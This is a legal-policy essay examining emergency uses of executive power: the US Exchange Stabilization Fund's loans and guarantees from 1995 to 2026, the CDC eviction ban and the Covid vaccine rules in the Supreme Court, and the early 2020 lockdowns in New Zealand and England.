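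Treasury secretaries had used this freedom for foreign policy well before 1995. The Cleveland Fed notes that the fund lent to Yugoslavia in 1988 and Hungary in 1990, although neither country's currency mattered much to the American economy.

### The Mexican loan of 1995

On 12 January 1995, with the peso collapsing, President Bill Clinton asked Congress to authorize $40 billion in loan guarantees to keep Mexico from defaulting on its bonds. The bill ran into trouble, and less than three weeks later Clinton went ahead without it, promising $20 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund alongside loans from the IMF and other international lenders. Congress had not formally voted the guarantees down. According to Russell Dean Covey's *Adventures in the Zone of Twilight*, the president preempted a debate that was still going on.

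Clinton did have the support of congressional leaders. In a joint statement of 31 January, reproduced in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement With Congressional Leaders on Financial Assistance to Mexico* (1995), they agreed that he had "full authority" under section 5302. Their agreement helped him a great deal politically but less legally, since congressional leaders cannot grant a power without a vote.

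The Treasury secretary signed the agreements on 21 February. They let Mexico swap pesos for dollars for either 90 days or up to five years, and let the United States guarantee Mexican government securities for up to ten years. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved the plan orally before the signing. Its head, Walter Dellinger, explained the reasoning in writing on 2 March in the Justice Department's *Use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund to Provide Loans and Credits* (1995).

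Dellinger argued that the whole package counted as dealing in foreign exchange and instruments of credit, because the swaps were loans of dollars against pesos and the guarantees worked like a line of credit. He also considered a package meant to steady the peso, put together with the IMF, entirely consistent with American obligations in the IMF. In any case, he added, the secretary decides what is necessary and his decision is final. To justify the long maturities, Dellinger relied on the exception for unique or emergency circumstances. In 1976 a Senate committee had listed political assassinations among the events that might justify a longer loan, and assassins had killed two leading Mexican politicians in 1994.

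He admitted that no earlier loan from the fund came close to this one in size or length. The nearest precedent was in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan approved loans to Mexico of up to one year. Clinton's formal statement to Congress, published in the White House's *House Document 104-44* (1995), was a little late. It is dated 9 March, more than two weeks after the signing.

Representative Bob Barr raised the most pointed objection in Congress. At a House hearing on 9 February, he suggested that the Treasury itself had once thought such loans unlawful, since in 1989 it had declined to use the fund for Poland and had asked Congress for legislation instead. Dellinger replied that Barr had misread the episode. The Treasury had told Congress that a loan to Poland would be legal if the secretary found it necessary and consistent with IMF obligations, but that he was very unlikely to be able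 to justify such a finding. Poland had no commitment of IMF support and could not guarantee repayment, and one Treasury official said a loan would be "much closer to foreign aid".

Dellinger was right about the record, but the Polish case raises another problem for his argument. It shows that the fund was limited by the secretary's own view of what he could justify, and a bolder secretary might have decided differently under the same statutory wording. Dellinger's appeal to finality has the same weakness, because it comes close to saying that the power extends as far as its holder believes it does. He also noted that Congress had repeatedly rejected bills to narrow the fund, including one in 1984 whose sponsor called it a "slush fund" for bailing out American banks. This is fairly weak evidence, because Congress leaves most laws alone most of the time, for many reasons.

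None of this makes the Mexican loan unlawful. Exchanging dollars for pesos in a currency crisis is about the most natural use of a statute on foreign exchange, and a legal opinion against it would be hard to write. Critics had a stronger argument when they attacked the statute itself. The Cato Institute, for instance, objected that using the fund for a president's foreign ventures raised questions about the separation of powers.

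Even if the president had full authority all along, he probably asked Congress first partly because of money. The fund could not easily have covered $40 billion. Even for half that sum, the Federal Reserve raised its limit on temporarily swapping dollars for the fund's foreign currency from $5 billion to $20 billion. A vote would also have spread the blame if Mexico had defaulted. The rescue shrank when Congress balked, but the size of the fund seems to have limited the rescue more than the law did.

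Congress responded mildly, requiring the president in a military spending act that year to certify that further help to Mexico had no projected cost and adequate backing. Clinton's certification appears in the Federal Register for 6 July 1995. The fund eventually lent Mexico $12 billion. Mexico repaid the loans by January 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Exchange Stabilization Fund of the U.S. Treasury Department*.

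### The guarantee of September 2008

A money market fund pools investors' cash, lends it for short periods to companies and governments, and tries to keep each share worth exactly one dollar. Investors can withdraw at any time, so many treated the funds like bank accounts, although the government did not insure them. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman Brothers' short-term debt. On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, it reported that its shares were worth 97 cents.

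Investors then pulled out of other money funds, including ones safer than Reserve Primary. *United States*, a Yale New Bagehot Project case study, puts the withdrawals at $439 billion between 10 September and 1 October. The Congressional Research Service gives a lower estimate of $250 billion. The withdrawals put many companies in danger of losing the money they used for daily operations, because money funds bought much of their short-term debt.

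The Treasury had no explicit power to deal with this. On 18 September, Secretary Henry Paulson sent the president a memorandum recommending a guarantee, and the next day Bush (2008), in *Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund*, approved up to $50 billion for it. The approval is a single sentence that cites the statute and gives no argument. For the argument one has to look at the press release of the same day, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds*. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

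1. Fear that shares would fall below one dollar had worsened the turmoil in global markets and made cash scarce.
2. This had pushed up some short-term interest rates and made exchange rates much more volatile.
3. Without a guarantee, there was a substantial risk of more instability around the world.
4. The secretary may deal in securities and instruments of credit consistently with American obligations in the IMF, so he could use the fund to prevent that.

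Alvarez and colleagues, one of whom was the Treasury's general counsel at the time, later gave a slightly different version, in which money funds that had to repay everyone at once would sell their assets at fire-sale prices. This would weaken the American economy further, and the dollar would fall.

Both versions are believable as economics, because a collapse of the money funds would have been a severe shock, and severe shocks move currencies. But almost any large domestic disaster would also weaken the economy and disturb the dollar. By this reasoning, the secretary could use a currency fund to respond to a wave of bank failures, a collapse in house prices or the bankruptcy of the car industry. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the rescues, warned that the Treasury might use the fund for other domestic activities that it could "plausibly" link to international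 financial stability.

The Treasury also paraphrased the statute loosely. Its press release referred to IMF obligations "to promote international financial stability", whereas the statute refers to exchange arrangements and exchange rates. The argument about a falling dollar relied on a purpose that Congress had deleted in 1976.

A defender could reply that since 1976 a transaction has not had to serve the dollar. It only has to be consistent with IMF obligations, and guaranteeing American savings does not breach any of them. The guarantee could also count as dealing in securities, because in legal form the Treasury promised to buy assets from participating funds at cost plus unpaid interest. Read literally, the statute probably covers the program. But Congress changed the wording in 1976 to suit floating exchange rates, and nothing suggests that it meant to create a general fund for domestic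 rescues. A court applying today's major questions doctrine would very likely want clearer permission before allowing the Treasury to guarantee trillions of dollars under a currency statute.

A court was unlikely to rule on whether the program was legal, because it protected the money funds and their investors, who therefore had no reason to challenge it. The Treasury did not publish a legal analysis, and the oversight panel criticized it for this. Alvarez and colleagues concede that the program was "novel and creative" but maintain that it was well within the secretary's discretion.

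### What $50 billion guaranteed

The program covered more than $3.2 trillion of holdings, or 93 percent of the industry's assets. The $50 billion behind it came to about 1.6 cents for every dollar guaranteed, while Reserve Primary's shares had lost 3 cents. If every participating fund had lost as much, the guarantee would have cost about $96 billion. The Treasury also could not have spent the whole $50 billion immediately. According to the Cleveland Fed, less than $17 billion of the Exchange Stabilization Fund's assets were in dollars, and the Treasury would have had to sell or swap the rest, mainly foreign currencies and IMF reserve assets.

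The officials who designed the program thought the sum was enough because they were fighting a panic and most of the funds' assets were sound. They also limited the program's possible losses. A money fund could join only if its shares had been worth at least 99.5 cents on 19 September, which excluded Reserve Primary. The guarantee covered only balances that investors held on that date, so nobody could gain by moving money from a bank into a fund. A fund that made a claim had to close and sell everything it owned, which gave its parent company a strong reason to cover a small loss itself.

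The government had projected losses of $2.5 billion, but nobody made a claim, and it collected $1.2 billion in fees before the program ended on 18 September 2009. The fees were roughly $4 to $6 a year for every $10,000 covered, and the oversight panel thought a commercial guarantor would have charged more. The panel credited the program with helping to stop the run, but how much it helped is less clear. On the day the program was announced, the Federal Reserve also announced loans to banks that bought assets from money funds, and scholars still disagree about which measure stopped the run.

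The Treasury's alternative to improvising a legal theory was to wait for Congress, which passed its main rescue law on 3 October. Improvising let it act two weeks sooner. In an ordinary year that would be a poor excuse for stretching a statute, but at the height of this run investors were withdrawing tens of billions of dollars a day, and waiting two weeks might have been too late. Officials acted despite lacking a proper power, but that lack determined where they found the money and how much of it they could promise.

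### Congress bans a repeat, then lifts the ban

The rescue law of 3 October 2008 dealt with the guarantee in two sentences, now 12 U.S.C. 5236 (*Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*). Congress in effect accepted what Paulson had done, telling him to repay the stabilization fund for anything it spent on the program. But it prohibited Paulson and his successors from using the fund for any future guarantee of American money market funds.

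The ban does not forbid other domestic uses of the fund or change the broad wording of section 5302, so the Treasury could still draw on the fund to back the Federal Reserve's lending programs in March 2020. Of the $215 billion the Treasury eventually made available for those programs, about $20 billion was the fund's own money.

Congress lifted the ban on money fund guarantees on 27 March 2020, in the CARES Act, but only until the end of that year. It copied the 2008 safeguard by limiting any guarantee to what an investor held the day before the announcement. It also agreed in advance to pay for claims that exceeded the fees. The Treasury ultimately offered no guarantee. Alvarez and colleagues complained in 2018 that the ban left the Treasury without emergency tools. The events of 2020 partly support their complaint, since Congress had to restore the power in the middle of a panic, although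 it did so within weeks.

### Argentina, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Argentina was spending its dollar reserves to hold up the peso before legislative elections on 26 October. On 9 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a $20 billion swap arrangement with Argentina's central bank and said that the United States had also bought pesos directly, as Fortune (2025) reported. This was the fund's first new support for a foreign government since a loan to Uruguay in 2002. The swap committed more than half of the fund's roughly $35 billion in liquid assets.

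Neither government published the terms, not even how long the arrangement would last. OMFIF's *Argentina, the US Treasury and the $20bn ‘swap’* (2025) observed that the word "swap" did not reveal much, because it means only that two parties exchange assets and later reverse the exchange. By the end of October, Argentina had drawn $2.5 billion. It had also bought IMF reserve assets worth $872 million from the Exchange Stabilization Fund in a separate deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025).

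Critics had trouble finding a law that the Treasury had broken. Senator Elizabeth Warren acknowledged in September that the Treasury had "extraordinary powers" under the 1934 act, but argued that Argentina did not meet the standard for using them. On 20 October, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) wrote that the fund was never intended for buying foreign currency outright without clear authorization, and asked Bessent which part of section 5302 he relied on and whether he had sought a legal opinion. Their questions were fair, but their objection to buying currency is weak because the statute explicitly mentions foreign exchange.

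Critics were more persuasive when they said that Argentina posed no systemic risk to its neighbors or the world economy. Bessent defended the support largely on strategic grounds, calling Argentina's success systemically important and saying that a stable Argentina served American interests in the hemisphere. President Trump also appeared to make the support depend on a good election result for his ally, President Javier Milei, which is hard to connect with orderly exchange arrangements. Still, the statute contains no test of motive, and the secretary's judgment is final.

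The best legal complaint concerns disclosure. In a letter of 17 December from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025), Warren and Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the administration that the Treasury had departed from past practice by withholding the agreement on national security grounds. They said it was breaking the reporting rules of the Gold Reserve Act and also the Case-Zablocki Act, which requires the executive to send international agreements to Congress. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats drew a contrast with 1995, when they said there had been "extensive engagement with Congress" over Mexico.

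The operation has gone well financially for the United States so far. Milei's party did better than expected in the elections, and Argentina repaid the $2.5 billion in December 2025, before reaching the six-month limit. Bessent claimed a profit of tens of millions of dollars. Argentina borrowed the money for the repayment from a multilateral lender, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina used multilateral funds to repay US$2.5 billion US swap*, so the debt moved to that lender. The swap arrangement was still active in February 2026.

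Some members of Congress have proposed barring the fund from supporting Argentina. The *Exchange Stabilization Fund Transparency Act*, a milder bipartisan bill from Shaheen and Grassley in May 2026, would require the Treasury to notify Congress at least 24 hours before committing money to a foreign borrower and to brief it within a week. It would not let Congress stop the loan.

Bessent has since used the fund again. In August 2026 the United States joined Japan in buying yen after the currency fell to a 40-year low, and Warren wrote to ask how much the Treasury had spent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bessent blasts Warren’s ‘sciolistic’ letter about yen policy*. The next month Bessent told an audience in Dallas that he believed he could use the American balance sheet "for foreign policy", The American Conservative reported. In October, when investors were more worried about Argentine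 debt than at any other time that year, a journalist asked him about further interventions. He brought up Argentina and said the United States could of course do it again, according to Maza (2026), in *El secretario del Tesoro de EE.UU. abrió la puerta a un nuevo*.

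## The US eviction ban and workplace vaccine rule during Covid-19

Judges rarely ruled on the loans and guarantees of 1995 and 2008, largely because these did not order anyone to do anything. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American officials instead used old statutes to give orders, as governments abroad did when they imposed lockdowns. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, barred landlords nationwide from evicting tenants who could not pay rent. In November 2021 the Labor Department required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. Landlords and employers clearly had the right to sue, and the Supreme Court eventually blocked both measures. By then the eviction ban had lasted almost a year, and the Labor Department had been able to enforce its rule for three days.

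### From fumigation to evictions

The CDC relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which Congress passed in 1944 (42 U.S.C. 264). The section first allows the Surgeon General to make and enforce regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading from one state to another (U.S. Code, 2014). It then says that, to carry out these regulations, he may provide for "inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination", the destruction of infected animals and articles, and "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". The CDC now exercises this power in his place.

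The dispute is over whether the list limits the grant. If it doesn't, the CDC may do whatever it considers necessary to stop a disease from crossing a state line, and the list only spells out some ways of enforcing its rules. If it does, "other measures" means measures like fumigation. The question hardly mattered before 2020, because the government had mostly used the section to quarantine infected people and to ban the sale of animals that carried disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

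In March 2020, Congress passed the CARES Act, which banned evictions for 120 days in housing with federal aid or federally backed loans. The ban expired on 24 July, and Congress did not renew it. Six weeks later, the CDC imposed its own ban, which covered every kind of rental housing.

The CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020) argues that evictions would spread the virus by pushing tenants into crowded housing. In a census survey, 32 percent of renters said they would move in with friends or family if evicted, and people who lived with an infected person were about six times as likely to catch the virus as other close contacts. Other tenants would end up in homeless shelters, some of which had had severe outbreaks. At one shelter in San Francisco, 67 percent of the people tested were infected. The order adds that about 15 percent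 of Americans who move go to another state, so a wave of evictions would spread the virus between states, which section 361 is meant to prevent.

The CDC also needed a reason to act in place of the states. A federal regulation, *Measures in the event of inadequate local control*, allows the agency's director to take "reasonably necessary" steps when a state's measures are insufficient. The director found that any protection weaker than the order was insufficient, so the order did not apply in places that already protected tenants at least as well.

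Most of this chain is plausible, but the link to interstate spread is weak. The 15 percent figure covers everyone who moves, including people who leave for a better job. Tenants evicted because they can't pay rent probably change states less often. The CDC later added that infections within a state lead to infections in other states. That is true, but the same reasoning would let the agency regulate almost anything that spreads disease.

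To be protected from eviction, tenants had to declare under penalty of perjury that they met an income limit (generally $99,000 a year) and could not pay in full because they had lost income or had extraordinary medical bills. They also had to be seeking government aid, paying what they could, and likely to become homeless or move into crowded housing if evicted. They still owed the rent, and landlords could evict them for other reasons, such as crime or damage to the property. A landlord who broke the order risked a year in jail and a fine of up to $100,000, or $250,000 if someone died as a result.

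### Extensions and conflicting rulings

The order, which President Trump's administration had issued, was due to expire on 31 December 2020. Congress extended it by one month in its year-end spending act, which also provided $25 billion to help tenants pay rent. Under President Joe Biden, the CDC then extended it three more times without Congress, to 31 March, 30 June and finally 31 July 2021.

The government later relied heavily on Congress's one-month extension of the ban. The CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions in Communities With Substantial or High Transmission* (2021) stated that Congress had approved the ban as an exercise of the agency's authority under section 361. This argument has some merit, because Congress described the order as one issued under that section and did not object. But the extension is weak support for a lasting power. Congress set an end date, and members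 may have legislated precisely because they doubted that the CDC could continue the ban alone.

Judges disagreed about the ban from the start. Federal trial judges in Georgia and Louisiana refused to block it in late 2020, and judges in Texas, Ohio and Tennessee ruled against it early in 2021. Realtor associations and rental managers in Alabama and Georgia brought the case that reached the Supreme Court. On 5 May 2021 a district judge in Washington ruled in their favor, holding that section 361 did not authorize the ban, but she suspended her ruling while the government appealed. On 2 June the appeals court in Washington left the suspension in place and viewed the government's case more favorably than she had. In July an appeals court in Cincinnati held in a separate lawsuit that the CDC lacked the power to impose the ban.

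The landlords had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay. On 29 June it refused by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the five, agreed with the landlords in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) that the CDC had exceeded its authority. He voted to leave the ban in place because it had only a few weeks to run, and that time would allow a more orderly distribution of rental aid. He wrote that the CDC would need "clear and specific congressional authorization" to extend the ban past 31 July. Since the four dissenting justices had voted to lift the stay, government lawyers could count five likely votes against another extension.

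### The lapse and the order of 3 August

The CDC had meant the July extension to be the last. Then the Delta variant arrived, and new cases rose from 19,000 on 1 July to 103,000 on 30 July.

On 29 July the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, announced that Biden would have strongly supported another extension of the ban but that the Supreme Court had ruled it out (*Statement by White House Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021). Biden asked Congress to pass an extension instead. The House of Representatives was due to leave for its August recess the next day, Good Morning America reported, and its Democratic leaders replied that an extension was up to Biden and the CDC. The ban lapsed on Saturday 31 July.

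Psaki presented Kavanaugh's warning as the ruling of the whole Supreme Court, but the Court had given no reasons for its June order, and no binding precedent forbade a new ban. Still, her reading was a sound prediction of how the Court would vote.

On Monday 2 August 2021, officials said at a White House briefing that the CDC had been "unable to find legal authority" even for an eviction ban limited to counties with high infection rates (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021). The next day, the CDC issued such a ban, to run until 3 October.

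Shortly before the CDC announced a new eviction ban, Biden (2021) said in *Remarks on the COVID-19 Response and National Vaccination Efforts* that it was "likely to face obstacles". According to KQED's *CDC Issues New Eviction Ban for Most of the Country*, he added that most of the scholarship considered it "not likely to pass constitutional muster". But he said "several key scholars" thought it might, and that even a ban that landlords challenged would probably give states and cities more time to pay out rental aid.

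The record of these few days is good evidence that officials believed they lacked the power. They had asked Congress for it and searched for other legal grounds before they knew the outcome. The lack of authority delayed them for three days and then led them to limit the ban to counties with substantial or high transmission, though over 80 percent of counties qualified on 1 August.

Pressure from fellow Democrats probably explains the administration's change of course better than any new legal finding. The Bulwark's *Biden Should Have Left the Evictions Moratorium to Congress* objected that the new ban still had no basis in the Constitution or any statute. Biden's remark about gaining time makes this criticism harder to answer, because a president who issues an order he expects the courts to strike down is taking advantage of their slowness. By 13 August the White House was defending the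 ban more firmly, and Psaki called it a proper use of the CDC's lawful authority. The legal argument was not frivolous, since three Supreme Court justices later came close to agreeing with it.

### The ruling of 26 August 2021

The landlords went back to the district judge, who agreed that the government was likely to lose but thought the appeals court's earlier decision prevented her from lifting the stay. On 20 August, the appeals court also refused to lift it. The landlords applied to the Supreme Court the same day, and six days later the justices ended the ban by six votes to three, without hearing oral argument. Kavanaugh and Chief Justice Roberts, who had both left the ban in place in June, voted to end it.

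In its unsigned opinion in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021), the majority interpreted section 361's grant of power in light of the measures the section lists. Those measures, such as fumigation and pest extermination, all act on the disease itself by finding, isolating or destroying it. An eviction spreads disease between states only if an infected tenant moves to another state. The majority thought it a stretch to treat a ban on evictions as the same kind of measure.

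Even if the text had been ambiguous, the justices would have wanted clearer permission from Congress for a measure of this size, under the major questions doctrine. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The justices used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental aid as a rough guide to the ban's economic impact. The ban also intruded on landlord-tenant law, which normally belongs to the states.

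The justices then asked what limits such a power would have, and the government could identify none except the CDC's own judgment of what was necessary. On that reading, the agency could order free grocery deliveries to the sick or free high-speed internet for people working from home.

The majority also considered the harm of further delay to landlords, many of whom had modest means and might never recover the unpaid rent. The government had gained three more months to distribute aid, and Congress had known for weeks that it would probably have to legislate. Citing the steel seizure case, the majority held that agencies may not "act unlawfully even in pursuit of desirable ends".

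Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the dissent, and his best argument was about quarantine. Nobody disputed that section 361 allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. In 1944 one of the drafters told Congress that the list was meant to authorize inspections and other steps needed to enforce a quarantine, which suggests it was not meant to narrow the agency's power. Breyer also found a precedent from January 1920, when New York's health department forbade landlords to remove people with influenza or pneumonia without its permission. He thought Congress would probably have excluded such measures explicitly if it had wanted to.

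But the tenants whom New York protected in 1920 were sick, while the CDC protected tenants because they could not pay, and most of them were presumably healthy. An order against evicting infected or exposed people would have been much closer to a quarantine and probably much easier to defend, though it would have helped far fewer tenants.

Breyer's objection to the procedure was stronger. He thought the Court should lift a stay only if the lower courts had clearly made a mistake, which was hard to show when appeals courts had split over the meaning of the statute. With over 90 percent of counties then experiencing high transmission rates, he would have waited for full briefing and argument. The majority could reply that the parties had already briefed the case twice and that the ban was due to expire in October.

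### What the ban achieved

The evidence that the ban reduced evictions is stronger than the evidence that it reduced disease. Researchers at Princeton University's Eviction Lab, whose work the CDC cited in August 2021, estimated that eviction filings fell to about half their usual level while the CDC's ban was in force. By another estimate, there were over 1.5 million fewer filings in 2020 than in 2019, though this includes the effect of state and local bans. Comparisons with earlier years probably overstate the bans' effect, because stimulus checks and unemployment benefits also helped tenants pay rent. Landlords still filed more than 450,000 eviction cases during the pandemic in a group of cities and states with about a quarter of the country's renting households.

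For evidence on how eviction bans affected the spread of Covid-19 and deaths from it, the CDC relied mainly on a study by Kathryn Leifheit and colleagues. They compared states that lifted their bans in 2020 with states that kept them, and estimated that lifting the bans caused over 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths nationally. Sixteen weeks or more after a state lifted its ban, its case rate was 2.1 times as high as in states that had kept theirs, and its death rate 5.4 times as high.

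These numbers look too large. Evictions might double the number of infections, but it is hard to see why they would then multiply deaths by five. The study also found a clear rise in deaths after 7 weeks but in cases only after 10, which is odd because people catch the virus before they die of it. States that dropped their eviction bans early probably relaxed in other ways too. The study adjusted for mask mandates, school closures and stay-at-home orders, but could not adjust for how careful people were.

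A simulation by Anjalika Nande and colleagues produced a smaller and more believable effect on individuals. In the model, ending a ban raised the risk of infection by 30 percent for evicted tenants and the people they moved in with. It also led to between 1,000 and 100,000 extra cases per million people, depending on how common evictions and infections were. The finding that ending bans increased infections is credible, but the range is too wide to give a useful estimate of how many infections the CDC prevented.

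The ban bought time for rental aid to reach tenants. State and local programs had helped only about 85,000 households by the end of March 2021 but helped about 290,000 in June alone, so each extension let many more tenants get money before their landlords could evict them. The August order added 23 days of protection.

### Two vaccine rules decided on the same day

On 5 November 2021 the Biden administration published two rules to get workers vaccinated. One came from the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and covered about 84 million workers at employers with at least 100 staff. The other came from the Department of Health and Human Services and covered about 10 million workers at health facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal insurance programs for older and poorer people. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the workplace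 rule in *NFIB v. OSHA*, by six votes to three, and allowed the health rule in *Biden v. Missouri*, by five votes to four.

OSHA issued the vaccine rule under an emergency power in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Normally the agency must publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which can take years. It may skip this step if workers face a "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents, or from "new hazards", and an emergency standard is necessary to protect them. The rule required workers either to get vaccinated or, if their employer allowed it, to take a weekly test and wear a mask. OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months.

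The majority held that Congress had empowered OSHA to make workplaces safe, not to regulate public health in general. It reasoned that people could also catch Covid at home, at school or at a ball game, so for most workers the virus was an everyday risk rather than an occupational one. It added that a vaccination, unlike a hard hat, stays with workers after they go home. OSHA could still regulate places where the job itself raised the risk, such as laboratories that handled the virus or especially cramped workplaces.

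The three dissenters replied that nothing in the 1970 act limits OSHA to dangers that exist only at work. The agency has long made rules about fire and faulty wiring, which also threaten people at home. They added that workers usually cannot choose whom they share a room with, or for how long. Their textual argument is strong, since a new and deadly virus fits the words "grave danger" and "new hazards" very well. The remark about vaccinations is also somewhat unfair, because the rule let employers offer masks and tests instead. The majority had a better argument about scale, because OSHA had never issued anything like this rule in its fifty years and the rule treated lifeguards and meatpackers alike.

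The health rule rested on a power to set conditions for federal money. Hospitals that take part in Medicare must meet a list of requirements, and any others that the secretary of health finds "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. The majority thought a vaccination requirement easily fitted this wording, because staff who catch a dangerous virus can pass it to patients. The department had long required facilities to control infections, and many states already required health workers to be vaccinated against diseases such as hepatitis B. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the government had pieced its authority together from scattered provisions, several of which dealt with routine administration. His objection had merit for some kinds of facility, because the statutes covering them had no such clear wording about health and safety.

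Like section 361, the Medicare provision has a list followed by a catch-all for whatever else the official finds necessary. The Supreme Court read section 361's catch-all narrowly in the eviction case but read the Medicare one broadly in the hospital case. One reason is that vaccinating a nurse protects patients fairly directly, whereas an eviction ban works through a long chain of events. The department was also extending a decades-old practice, and it was setting conditions on federal money, while the CDC had threatened landlords with jail.

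These differences decided the outcome, but only two of the nine justices, Roberts and Kavanaugh, voted differently in the two cases because of them. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett would have blocked both rules, and Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan would have allowed both. To predict whether an emergency rule would survive, a government lawyer had to guess what Roberts and Kavanaugh would think of it.

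Lack of legal authority constrained the Labor Department far more than it had the CDC. One appeals court suspended the workplace rule within days of its publication, and another reinstated it only on 17 December 2021. OSHA planned to begin enforcing the rule on 10 January 2022, three days before the Supreme Court blocked it, and withdrew it on 26 January. The separate vaccine rule for health care workers stayed in force until August 2023.

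## Lockdowns ordered before the law was in place: New Zealand and England in 2020

The eviction ban and the workplace vaccine rule were written orders that people could read and challenge. But in March 2020 the governments of New Zealand and the United Kingdom told people to stay at home before any legal order required it. The gap lasted nine days in New Zealand and three in England. Both governments had the legal authority for a lockdown, under public health statutes that judges later found broad enough, but had not yet used it to keep people at home.

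### New Zealand's powers and the first nine days

New Zealand's emergency health powers are in section 70 of the Health Act 1956. They closely resemble powers in a statute of 1900, and officials had used earlier versions against smallpox, influenza and polio, according to the High Court of New Zealand's *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (2020). They belong to medical officers of health, doctors who normally cover one district each. The Director-General of Health, who heads the health ministry, may use them anywhere in the country if he is suitably qualified. They become available when the health minister authorizes their use, or during a state of emergency or an epidemic notice. Two of them mattered in 2020:

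- Paragraph (f) lets the officer require people, places or things to be "isolated, quarantined, or disinfected as he thinks fit".
- Paragraph (m) lets the officer close all premises of a stated kind and forbid people to congregate in outdoor places of amusement or recreation.

On 23 March Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that a full lockdown would begin in 48 hours. An epidemic notice took effect on 25 March, and the same day the Director-General, Ashley Bloomfield, issued an order under paragraph (m). It closed all premises except homes, essential businesses and a few others, and it banned outdoor gatherings where people did not keep their distance. It did not require anyone to stay at home, so people could still lawfully visit friends in private houses, as the New Zealand Law Society's *Case testing the legal basis for New Zealand's COVID-19 response is heard* points out.

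Officials told the public something much stricter. On the evening of 25 March the civil defense agency sent an alert to mobile phones across the country, saying people must stay where they were that night and have physical contact only with those they lived with. The government's website told people not to go hunting or hiking. Ardern said there would be no tolerance for people who broke the rules, and the police commissioner, Mike Bush, said a couch at home was better than a cold bench in a police cell. By 30 March the police had arrested three people for persistent breaches. Bloomfield did not issue an order under paragraph (f) requiring everyone to stay at home except for essential trips until 3 April.

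### Why the instruction was unlawful

Andrew Borrowdale, a former parliamentary lawyer, sued. He accepted that the lockdown was a reasonable response to the virus and argued only that the government had imposed it unlawfully. The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 requires any limit on freedom of movement, assembly or association to be prescribed by law and justifiable in a free society. On 19 August 2020 three judges held that the stay-at-home instruction had been necessary and proportionate but had not been prescribed by law for its first nine days.

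The government's lawyers argued that officials had only been giving guidance. The judges replied that officials had spoken of rules, repeatedly used the word "must" and threatened enforcement, and that the judges themselves had understood the instructions at the time as a legal duty. The lawyers also argued that nobody's rights were limited until the police acted against someone. The judges answered that, by that reasoning, a government could forbid people to attend church without limiting religious freedom until it arrested a worshipper at the church door.

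The government's fallback argument was that the announcements themselves could count as a requirement to isolate, since paragraph (f) does not call for a written order. But the power belonged to Bloomfield, not Ardern, and at his press conferences he had only "encouraged" and "strongly urged" people to stay at home. When he publicly explained the legal basis of the lockdown on 27 March, he mentioned only the closure of premises and the ban on gatherings. Because breaking a requirement under section 70 is a crime, the judges held that the officer must impose it clearly and cannot do so by implication or after the fact.

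This is a strict reading, but the prime minister's political authority did not allow her to exercise Bloomfield's power for him. The police also lacked an adequate power of their own. An emergency statute let them order a person to stop an activity that might substantially contribute to the emergency, but the judges doubted that merely leaving home qualified.

Bloomfield testified that officials needed to move and "had no time to sort out the exact details". They had expected about two weeks at a lower alert level and got two days. The judges thought officials had most likely misunderstood what the first order covered or how far the police's powers went. So the law did not hold officials back, since Bloomfield could have issued the second order on 25 March. The judges accepted that he would have if he had thought it necessary.

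The remedy was a declaration that the government had acted unlawfully. The government's lawyers had argued against even that, because the period was over and Bloomfield could easily have made the instruction lawful. The judges found the question finely balanced but granted the declaration. They reasoned that people must be able to find out what they may be punished for, and that courts should watch this most carefully in an emergency. The declaration had little practical effect. Attorney-General David Parker said the government did not think there were any consequences, according to RNZ (2020).

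Borrowdale lost his other claims. He had argued that paragraph (f) covers only individuals, so Bloomfield could not use it to quarantine a whole country of mostly healthy people. The judges answered that anyone might have been infected. They also noted that in 1925 officials had used similar powers to keep children across the North Island out of schools and theaters during a polio epidemic. They read the paragraph broadly because the powers apply only in emergencies and have built-in limits. American judges tend to be more suspicious when officials put an old health statute to a large new use, as the eviction case showed.

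1News' *Court of Appeal rejects 2020 Covid-19 lockdown was illegal* (2021) reported that Borrowdale appealed only on the claims he had lost, so the finding about the nine days was not at issue. RNZ's *Appeal over legality of 2020 Covid-19 level 4 lockdown dismissed* (2021) reported that New Zealand's Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 2 November 2021, holding that Parliament had meant to give Bloomfield this authority.

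By then the government no longer relied on section 70 for its lockdowns. Parliament had passed the COVID-19 Public Health Response Act, which took effect on 13 May 2020 and was due to expire after two years. New Zealand's High Court approved of the change because it saw section 70 as a tool for an urgent first response and thought elected lawmakers should decide on longer restrictions.

### England's choice between two statutes

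Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, announced England's lockdown on 23 March 2020. The health secretary did not make the regulations enforcing it until 1 p.m. on 26 March. They forbade people to leave home without a reasonable excuse, banned most public gatherings of more than two people, and made it a crime to break these rules.

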